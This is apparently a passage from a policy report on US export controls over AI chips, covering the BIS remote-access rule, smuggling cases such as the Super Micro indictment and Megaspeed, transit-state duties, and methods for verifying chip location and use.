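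Section 744.24 restricts exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip in a Texas data centre has undergone none of these, so National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing rented from it. An ordinary Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without a BIS licence, but at a single site in Japan the operator would need one if the company used more than 757. OFAC's rules would not prevent the Texas rental either, unless the company was under sanctions.

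American authorities have more ways to deal with this apparently large gap at home than they would abroad. They can demand records from a provider in Texas and search the building with a warrant, but in Japan they would need the Japanese government's help to do either. Even so, a provider with no duty to identify its customers may have few useful records to hand over. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train large models with dangerous uses. It had not adopted the proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later.

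### The dispute over legal authority

Congress gave BIS its power over dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act clearly lets BIS consider what a buyer will do with a chip, and BIS has long refused licences on that basis. BIS therefore has a strong legal basis for requiring a licence for new chips going to a data centre with large Chinese customers.

BIS has less legal support for controlling chips that are already installed. The only new event is the owner selling computing time to someone else, which closely resembles the service that BIS used to say it did not regulate. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as extending licence requirements to services that companies provide through controlled items. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for the whole rule.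 BIS can answer that the definition of an in-country transfer has long included a change of end use. That answer is reasonable when a new tenant takes over a whole data centre, but hard to justify when an existing customer rents a few more machines.

BIS weakened its own case by asking Congress for clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Representative Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators have backed a Senate version, which has not passed. If the bill has not become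 law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Besides supporting the existing rule, the act is meant to cover foreigners' access to computing in the United States, according to Tang and Tran, which would let BIS deal with the Texas data centre. BIS would still have to write a rule and choose a threshold before the act required anyone to check the North Korean company. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected that companies would need to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions.

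A provider that thinks BIS has gone too far cannot easily challenge it in court. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review of agency rules, although a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded the statute, for example when contesting a penalty. Most providers will probably comply because they depend on American chips.

It is also unclear who will decide how to apply the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Companies must apply to BIS for licences and need it to interpret a rule it did not write.

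### Industry's objections and the replies

Data-centre companies object most strongly to cost and uncertainty. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure shows that the market reacted quickly, but delayed business may return once BIS starts issuing licences. The rule was also meant to cause some of this loss, since its purpose is to reduce large rentals to Chinese companies.

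The burden on other customers is harder to justify. A European firm with no Chinese owners may have to tell its data-centre operator whom it trains models for, even if it considers this a trade secret. BIS could reduce the problem by letting an independent auditor confirm the answer without passing on the names. It could also publish a method for measuring computing across linked sites, since operators now have to invent their own.

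American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as restrict its adversaries. Providers that lose Chinese customers have less money for new data centres, and every provider must spend more on compliance. However, American AI companies may gain, because they currently compete with Chinese laboratories for scarce chips.

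Another objection is that the rule will help Chinese chipmakers. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said the rule would raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chipmakers with "the whole Chinese market". Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, said Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and domestic makers could not meet demand, though this might begin to change in 2027. The rule will therefore probably restrict Chinese AI companies most in its first years, and less as they find replacements.

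There is also a security case for allowing some rentals. A Chinese company that owns an H200 in Shanghai can use it for years without American oversight, while a provider in Japan can cut off a customer in minutes. Licensing partly reflects this difference. BIS applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese group seeks to buy chips for a subsidiary in Japan, but reviews large rentals there case by case. It could use rental licences to require records of who used the chips and for what, which it cannot easily obtain from a buyer in China.

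China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect Chinese interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. An operator with business in China may therefore face a lawsuit there if it cuts off a Chinese customer to comply with BIS requirements.

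## How chips pass through third countries and what transit states must do

Checking a data centre's customers is of little use if its chips have been moved elsewhere. Smugglers need a country where advanced chips can arrive lawfully and leave without being noticed. In the cases made public so far, that country has usually been in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026, an exporter could in practice send H100s to an ordinary buyer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand without a US licence. Sales to China required a licence, so a buyer could avoid the controls by taking delivery in one of these countries and lying about where the chips would go next.

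### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server builder Super Micro, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker from Taiwan. Prosecutors in New York charged both men and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, who was still at large. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Department of Justice accuses them of arranging to send servers with controlled AI chips to China without a licence. Each man faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and up to five years on each of two further counts, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States. All three are presumed innocent, and the account below is the prosecution's.

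The indictment names neither Super Micro nor its chief executive, Charles Liang, according to a company statement in Fortune (2026).

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, what to order from Super Micro. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives also wrote false records naming Company-1 as the final user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

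Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not say how much of that reached China in total, but they say at least $510 million of servers did between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If each server cost $300,000 and held eight chips, that would be 1,700 servers and 13,600 chips. If the chips were H100s or H200s, their combined TPP would be about 215 million, roughly 18 times what a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

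The rush that spring may have been partly due to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licences for Southeast Asia too from 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department dropped the rule just before that date, but a buyer in April could not have counted on that.

Prosecutors say the defendants also tried to hide that the servers were gone by setting out thousands of non-working copies where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Super Micro's own auditors visited in August 2025. Later, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummy servers and their boxes, and a surveillance camera filmed them. The department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the inspectors were deceived.

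### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a less clear case. In three years it grew from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of American chips, The Indian Express reported, citing CNN. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 graphics processors.

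Press reports have since put the number of restricted chips that allegedly reached China through Megaspeed at about 240,000, far more than the company was known to have imported by the end of 2025. Either Megaspeed kept buying heavily in 2026 while two governments were looking into it, the earlier count missed many imports, or the alleged number is too high.

A claim that chips "reached" Chinese companies could mean that the companies used them remotely or that the chips were shipped to China. Megaspeed rents out computing power, and before November 2026 a Chinese company could use its chips in Malaysia over a network without clearly breaking American law. Shipping the same chips to China without a licence was illegal. A report that Chinese companies were using 240,000 chips remotely would therefore be much less serious than a report that 240,000 chips were missing from the data centres where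 they should have been.

The company denies wrongdoing and says the reports about its business and supply chain lack verifiable evidence. Its chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, said in November that it takes American export law "extremely seriously". Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no sign of diversion.

Singapore's police and customs service opened their inquiry in February 2025. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports the account that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published on 12 November 2026. Several companies, including Megaspeed, had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police investigated whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore.

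The ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials came to check on the company's shipments. Singapore's own inquiry had begun four months earlier. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who had run the company, was present at the check. The police interviewed her that day and took her passport. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport, and she left the country that day. Singapore gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because the police believed she had given inaccurate information to play down her role.

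Her role is hard to establish. The Straits Times reports that she was a director from March to November 2023, while Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025, about two months after she attended the BIS check. Both dates may be right, since she could have stayed at the company after she stopped being a director. But an inspector who relied on the register of directors would not have known that she still mattered to the company.

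The police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people in November, none of whom had been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

The case also reached Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid inquiries into his relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the espionage claim groundless, and Singapore says it was not investigating her for espionage. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected Nvidia's checks on a large customer, which is the central question for export enforcement. Still, the affair drew attention to the weakness of a system in which the seller decides how closely to check its best customers.

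### How large the trade is

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips went to China in about three months of 2025.

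The Super Micro figures suggest that the newspaper's minimum was well below the real total. If the indictment is right, one network moved $510 million of servers in about three weeks of the same spring. That would be half of the newspaper's total, from a single buyer. This network may have been half the trade, but it seems more likely that others were also operating without outsiders noticing.

These numbers are easy to misuse. The same chip may appear in two estimates if two reporters traced it separately, and a count of smuggled chips may include chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents. The dollar figures for servers include memory, networking parts and the smuggler's margin as well as the chips.

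Smugglers still have customers for Nvidia's H200 and newer B200 chips, even though the January policy allows licensed sales of the H200. Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, the policy does not cover the B200, and military buyers would not get a licence for either chip.

### What the cases have in common

In each case, the allegations centre on a buyer that said it would use the hardware itself, in a country where Americans could sell it freely. The first sale looks ordinary because the seller's records name a real company at a real address. Until the servers leave that address, the only breach of export rules is often a false statement.

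Another case from 2026 follows the same pattern through Thailand. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China. The sums are much smaller than in the Super Micro case. Two of the three defendants are Americans, as is Liaw, so the trade apparently depends on people inside the United States as much as on brokers abroad.

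Evidence ends up in several countries. In the Singaporean inquiry, the police had the companies' customs declarations, but they needed records from the places the servers had come from and gone to. They asked Super Micro, whose cooperation the ministry calls limited. Singapore raised the problem with American officials at a meeting in July 2025 and has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025. As of November 2026, it said it had received little help.

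American officials often complain that transit states do too little, but in this case the complaint is that the United States did too little. The Justice Department may have had a good reason to hold back, because it was preparing its own case against a founder of the same company. But as a result, Singapore lacked the supplier records it had requested when it had to decide in February 2026 whether to keep Alice Huang's passport. Prosecutors in New York unsealed the Super Micro indictment three weeks after she left. The American evidence might not have changed Singapore's decision, since no public document links her to the three defendants.

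### What binds a transit state

A transit state's duties differ greatly by destination. UN resolutions require every state to inspect cargo bound for North Korea and seize any servers in it. They impose no such duty for servers bound for China, because no resolution restricts the sale of AI chips to China. If a customs officer in Singapore finds a crate of H200s addressed to Shenzhen, the shipment may breach American law, but perhaps no law that the officer enforces.

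National law fills some of this gap. Most trading states have an act that requires permits for listed strategic goods, and the lists mostly follow those of international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. These groups, which work by consensus and in Wassenaar's case include Russia, have not adopted the American thresholds for AI chips. A state that wants to control such chips must therefore add them to its own list or use a catch-all clause. Doing so means siding with Washington in its dispute with China, which is the largest trading partner of Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

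American pressure is the third source of obligation, and for AI chips it is probably the strongest. The United States cannot order Malaysia to inspect a warehouse, but it can make chips harder for Malaysian companies to get and tie the matter to tariffs. Wong reported in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that Malaysia tightened its rules in July 2025, just after receiving an American letter that set a 25% tariff on its exports and warned about goods rerouted through third countries.

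Enforcement can also damage diplomatic relations. In March 2021, Malaysia extradited a North Korean businessman, Mun Chol Myong, to the United States on money-laundering charges, and North Korea broke off relations with Malaysia in response. Malaysia could bear that loss easily, but a similar break with China would hurt it much more.

### Singapore, Malaysia, the Emirates and South Korea

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits to export or transship listed goods and, in some cases, to carry them in transit. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it expects companies to take them into account and will act against anyone who uses a Singaporean business to evade them by fraud.

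This is why the Singaporean cases centre on deception. Between February 2025 and July 2026, prosecutors charged four individuals and companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in buying servers. The first three, charged in February 2025, were men accused of deceiving suppliers about where the servers would end up. The maximum sentence for this kind of fraud is 20 years, the same as the American maximum for an export violation.

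Fraud is difficult to prove because a prosecutor has to show that the supplier was misled, which takes the supplier's records and preferably its witnesses. A defendant could answer that the supplier's own managers knew the real destination. If those managers were part of the scheme, as the New York indictment alleges in that case, fraud becomes harder to prove in the cases where the diversion is largest. A simple offence of exporting AI chips without a permit would avoid this problem, because what the supplier's staff knew would not matter.

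Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export, transship or carry in transit any high-performance AI chip of American origin, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. The ministry imposed this requirement under the catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, without waiting to amend the list of strategic goods. The clause also requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that an unlisted item will be misused.

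An analyst at the Malaysian broker TA Securities told Wong that the ministry was trying to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of chip controls. This failed, because Malaysia is one of the five countries in the November 2026 rule. That could discourage other governments from adopting their own controls early. Malaysia's rule may still help its companies, because BIS now considers a country's own controls when it reviews licence applications.

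A permit rule mainly affects companies that ship openly. A logistics firm that puts servers in unmarked boxes will not apply for a permit, and customs officers will find the boxes only if they search or someone tips them off. The rule also does not cover chips that stay in the country. Engineers from one Chinese company reportedly flew 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained models on American chips in a data centre there, and planned to take the models home. The Malaysian government said in June 2025 that it was looking into such reports, but the company probably did not need a Malaysian permit, because no chips left the country. The November rule would require an American licence for such a project if it was large enough.

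To control the chips that leave, a state should first know how many came in. Wong says the Malaysian permit applies to chips "entering or leaving" the country, while Mondaq says it covers only chips leaving or in transit. Mondaq's version fits an export control act better. If it is right, Malaysia has no register of the chips inside its borders that it could use to detect missing ones.

Trade figures are a poor guide to where advanced chips end up. Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to Singapore, but shipments to the country accounted for less than 2%. The larger figure mostly reflects customers who have their bills sent to Singapore, so it is little help in finding diverted chips. A register would be more useful if importers had to declare each advanced chip, with its serial number and the address where it will run. This would add little work for an honest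 data centre, which keeps such a list anyway.

The United Arab Emirates' 2021 non-proliferation law covers exports, reexports, transit, transshipment and brokering of listed goods. The country has more to lose than most by misusing chips, because its AI agreement with the United States depends on American approval of each recipient. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires companies to get permission to export strategic goods and, in certain cases, to move them through Korean ports. A separate law requires the unification minister's approval for anything going to North Korea.

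| | Own permit rules | Public enforcement | US licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Listed strategic goods; foreign unilateral controls not enforced | Fraud charges over server purchases | Yes, since November 2026, unless the recipient is US-headquartered |
| Malaysia | High-performance US AI chips, since July 2025 | Inquiry into Chinese use of local data centres | Yes, since November 2026, with the same exemption |
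| United Arab Emirates | Listed goods, including in transit | No widely reported chip case | Yes, except for approved recipients |
| South Korea | Listed strategic goods, including some transit | Seizures of ships suspected of North Korean trade | No, for an ordinary Korean buyer |

Restricted goods can still pass through South Korea to China despite South Korea's good standing. Applied Materials sent chipmaking machines to China through its Korean subsidiary without a licence. BIS punished the American parent, and South Korea kept its favourable treatment.

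All four states are much stricter about North Korea than about China. Singapore, for example, has banned all commercial trade with North Korea since November 2017 and has jailed a trader for supplying it with luxury goods. On paper, Singapore's law is therefore stricter about sending an old gaming card to Pyongyang than about sending an H200 to Shenzhen.

### The licence for five countries

Under the November 2026 US rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes these countries as presenting a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Of the five, only Brazil was not a transit point in any of the cases described above.

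The licence requirement also covers reexports and transfers within each country. A Malaysian company now needs a BIS licence to sell 100 used H100s to another Malaysian company. Diversion may begin with a local resale like this, when a reputable company sells its chips to a less reputable buyer.

Chips already in transit when BIS published the rule on 19 November do not need the new licence if they arrive within 30 days.

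BIS decides applications case by case. Officials consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A data-centre company in Johor can therefore lose an order because of its government's failures. This is hard on the company, but it gives the company a reason to lobby its government for better controls, which it can do more effectively than any American official.

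The five countries face a stricter licensing policy than many countries that already needed licences. A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for destinations in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, two older lists of countries that Washington treats with some caution. Singapore has never been on either list, yet applications for Singapore do not get that presumption. BIS may regard the busiest routes as riskier than the less friendly governments.

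Exports to companies that are headquartered in the United States, or have an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the licence requirement. The exporter only has to file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep installing Nvidia's newest chips in a Malaysian data centre, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence.

BIS has a security argument for the exemption, since it can demand records from an American parent and punish it at home. The exemption also protects a large American industry from a rule aimed at smugglers, and Malaysian or Brazilian companies may reasonably suspect that this was part of its purpose. The exemption's weakness is that a headquarters is easy to acquire. Someone who now sets up a front company in Singapore could set one up in Delaware instead and give it a Singaporean branch. The monthly reports would at least give BIS a list of such companies.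 If someone reads the reports, an unknown buyer that suddenly takes a thousand servers should stand out.

With the rule, BIS also warns governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists are restrictions on their exports to the United States, new chip licence requirements, a lower standing in American export law, and Entity List entries or temporary export bans for the people involved. BIS does not define "tolerate", so Singapore, which investigates diversion but declines to enforce American controls as such, might consider itself cooperative when Washington does not.

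Singapore had set out that position on 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, in a statement that reads as a defence against the charge of tolerating diversion. It stressed that Singapore had started its investigation without being asked, and that the United States had not provided the help it needed. Malaysia had earlier responded to the same pressure by legislating. Malaysia's approach better fits what BIS's new review policy rewards, but Singapore's is more useful in a particular case because it put people before a court.

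### Whether the Emirates are a sixth country

Accounts differ on whether the rule created the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight list the Emirates alongside the five countries as subject to a new requirement, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. A&O Shearman say the Emirati requirement already followed from a separate rule of July 2026.

The text of the November rule supports A&O Shearman. BIS names five countries as presenting an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Emirates are not among them. The confusion comes from the Emirates' change of country group. They used to be in Country Group D:4, so advanced chips needed a licence to go there. The July rule moved them into the favoured group A:5 from 10 July, according to an official abstract (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Most A:5 countries need no chip licence, but Mondaq's *Moving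 Up The Country Ladder* notes that the July rule kept the requirement for the Emirates. When BIS went back to requiring licences by country group in November, it had to name the Emirates to keep this existing requirement, because the groups alone no longer covered them.

Approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates can get chips without a licence. They include Emirati government agencies, certain American AI companies and two Emirati companies, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. The US government can use each extension decision to ask where the chips are. Everyone else in the Emirates needs a licence, with a presumption of approval.

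The Emirates have better terms than Singapore, although both are trading hubs that handle a lot of transit cargo. Closer supervision of named recipients might justify the difference. The July rule cites military and commercial ties and the AI agreement of May 2025, which suggests that diplomacy mattered at least as much as the risk of diversion.

### Cambodia's three ships

Cambodia shows that a small transit state can enforce sanctions when its duty is clear and it is under pressure to act. Jooheon Kim (2026), in *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says*, reports on a US government memorandum published on 2 December 2026. According to the memorandum, Cambodia seized the ships for carrying North Korean cargo in violation of UN sanctions, and the seizures were part of continuing American efforts to strengthen Cambodian enforcement.

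States have a stronger legal basis for stopping banned trade with North Korea than for stopping chips on their way to China. Under resolution 2397, a state must seize, inspect and impound a ship in its port if it has reasonable grounds to believe the ship took part in such trade. Cambodia did not have to weigh American wishes against Chinese ones, at least formally, because China voted for the resolution.

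Cambodia had acted on similar grounds before. In March 2020 it detained the tanker *Courageous* in port. The United States investigated the case, and its prosecutors said a Singaporean businessman had used the ship to deliver fuel to North Korea. A court in New York ordered the ship's forfeiture the following year.

Cambodia's standing with Washington has improved over the same period. The State Department took it off the list of arms-embargoed countries on 7 November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it from Country Group D:5 in early 2026 to match. Cambodian companies and their subsidiaries abroad used to face a presumption of denial when seeking licences for AI chips. Because Cambodia is also in Group D:1, its buyers should now get a presumption of approval, which is better than Singapore gets. The State Department explained the decision mainly by Cambodia's pursuit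 of peace and its cooperation on defence and crime, so it would be wrong to call it a reward for seizing ships, though other governments may see it that way.

Ships are much easier to track and intercept than chips. A cargo ship broadcasts its position, satellites can photograph it when it stops broadcasting, and it must eventually dock. Five hundred H200s would fit in a single lorry. Cambodia's record is therefore good evidence that it is willing to enforce the sanctions, but weak evidence that it could stop smuggled electronics.

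### Whether the trade with China also supplies North Korea

No public evidence shows that a chip diverted to China has gone on to North Korea. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the final customers were in China, and the Singaporean ministry does not mention North Korea in its account of the Megaspeed inquiry. The three chips that North Korean scientists have named are too old and too weak to need such a smuggling network. The case for a link rests on Kim Min-jung's argument that a growing illegal trade in China makes powerful chips easier for North Korean agents to buy, and on one anonymous account of orders placed through trading companies.

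North Korean procurement agents and the networks in these cases both use front companies, brokers, false papers and third countries. Most smugglers use these methods, whatever they are moving, so the similarity does not show that the two groups share a supplier.

The lack of evidence should not be very reassuring either, because North Korea would need so little. One server with eight H100s would greatly improve on its known hardware. That server would be about one in 1,700 of those in the $510 million worth that allegedly went to China in three weeks. Smugglers who have lied to the manufacturer and the Commerce Department have no reason to keep honest records of their sales, and a dealer in Shenzhen who resold a single machine for cash might leave no trace that anyone outside China could find.

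The best proof of diversion would be a recovered chip with a serial number. After North Korea launched a rocket in December 2012, the South Korean navy salvaged parts of it from the sea, and the UN Panel of Experts traced foreign components to manufacturers in several countries. Investigators could not recover an AI chip from a Pyongyang server room this way, but they might recover chips from drones and missiles. If one were a recent model, its maker could name the first buyer. To trace the chip from there, investigators would need every transit state along the route to have kept its records.

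## How to verify where chips are and who uses them

Shipping records show where a chip was supposed to go, but someone still has to check that it is there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that could narrow this gap, and they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could put each one in place within about a year.

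Verification covers a chip's location, its user and its use. Location checks test whether the chip is still in the place or country that BIS authorised. User checks test whether the buyer or renter is a legitimate customer or a front for a restricted one. Use checks test whether the customer is doing something forbidden with the computing power, such as designing weapons. Each check needs its own evidence, because a front company can rent a chip that is still in its authorised location.

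| Question | Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Checks of export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| | On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| | Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| | Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
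| | Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| | Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Who has it? | Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| | Audits of those customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| What is it used for? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
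| | Audits of computing capacity sold | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald rate a method's effectiveness "high" if state-linked organisations, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to smuggle would struggle to evade it. A method gets "medium" if a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" if one with moderate resources could. The ratings are based on the two researchers' judgement rather than tests, and some look generous. For example, the researchers rate delay-based checks "high" but also describe ways to fool these checks that a capable state could probably use.

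### On-site inspections

BIS or an auditor first collects the export licence, a map of the server racks and a list of serial numbers. At the data centre, the inspector confirms the identity of the staff, picks chips at random and compares their serial numbers with the list. The inspector then photographs the equipment and writes a report for BIS.

It isn't necessary to look at every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, a random sample of *n* serial numbers will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about

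1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance is only 18% if one in a hundred is missing. Inspections are therefore good at catching a company that has sold much of its stock, but not one that has sold a single server.

The main cost of inspections is labour, since inspectors have to travel to each site and spend time there. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve inspections for risky exports and cases where another check has found something odd.

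Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building, and export papers alone do not show this. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one pre-approval programme, and could extend this requirement to other data centres.

Staged equipment can mislead even an inspector with a good list. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants intended their dummy servers to do this, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore turn the machines on and, where possible, verify the chips' identities electronically.

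Inspectors may also have a reason not to check carefully. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. According to The New York Times, prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

Video can replace some of the visits. The data centre can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack or have the employee hold up a code to make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed.

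Any inspection, in person or by video, covers only the sites the inspector knows about. In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. It later began to consider all the information it had about a country, and BIS would similarly need to combine inspections with trade data and tips.

### Random return requests

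BIS could also have owners send chips in for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. It would keep a register of chips' serial numbers and owners and select chips from it at random. The owner of each selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it through an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. BIS would investigate any chip that failed to arrive or showed signs of tampering.

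The burden on a large data centre would be small, because it already swaps out broken chips. Engineers at an American supercomputing centre replaced roughly five of their 1,056 A100s and H100s a year, or about 0.45%. BIS could lend the owner a spare while checking the original. The government would bear most of the cost, since it would need secure storage and trained staff at each post. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

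The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It might be too long, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A smuggler with a few chips to retrieve could bring them back in time, though each trip would cost money and risk a customs search. Requiring the courier to collect the chip at the registered address would make this harder.

An owner could also move the serial-number label from a missing chip to another one. To rule this out, embassy staff would need to plug the chip in and read its built-in identity, which takes more skill than comparing a label with a list. Even without return requests, investigators could use the register to find the last known owner of a recovered chip.

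### Delay-based location checks

A signal takes time to travel, so the speed of a chip's reply limits how far away it can be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the answer. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 ÷ 2

For a round trip of 4 milliseconds, that is 4 × 200 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres.

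Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. If the chip's reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the request, the chip is within about 400 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre.

A slow reply proves much less, since internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, where Grunewald works, gives average round trips of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor on a poor connection, so the reply doesn't show whether the chip was smuggled. IAPS suggests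 setting a fixed time limit and treating the location of any slower chip as unconfirmed.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of each one. If the same chip responds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of that city. Singapore is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there or in neighbouring Johor Bahru, where many of Johor's data centres are. But part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra lies within both circles, so the two readings still do not establish which country the chip is in. With very good landmark coverage, some recent methods have a median error under 10 kilometres.

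The timing helps locate a chip only if that chip sends the reply. Otherwise, an ordinary computer in Johor could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that should never leave the hardware. The landmark sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with its key. A computer in Johor without the key would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the extra delay would expose the forwarding. Signing also takes time, but that can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

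An owner can always delay a chip's reply. In one set of experiments, researchers added delays that moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A fixed time limit removes most of the benefit of delaying, since a chip that replies too late fails the test.

Speeding up a reply is harder. A smuggler could lease a private fibre line, known as dark fibre, to avoid the queues and detours of the public internet, and this could fool a system calibrated to normal internet delays. Dark fibre cannot beat the limit of 200 kilometres per millisecond, though a radio or satellite link might. A stricter system could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which nothing can beat. A 4-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 600 kilometres of the landmark, still far from Shenzhen. IAPS expects the stricter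 limit to fail many chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half, when they are close to a landmark but on slow connections. This matters most near a border, where the time limit has to be very short.

Hackers could also take over the landmarks. In one study, controlling a third of them was enough to shift the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks inside China would give more precise readings but would be easier for Chinese agencies to tamper with.

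The method does not work until chips are installed and connected. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could not respond to a landmark, and stealing them from the warehouse would not set off an alarm.

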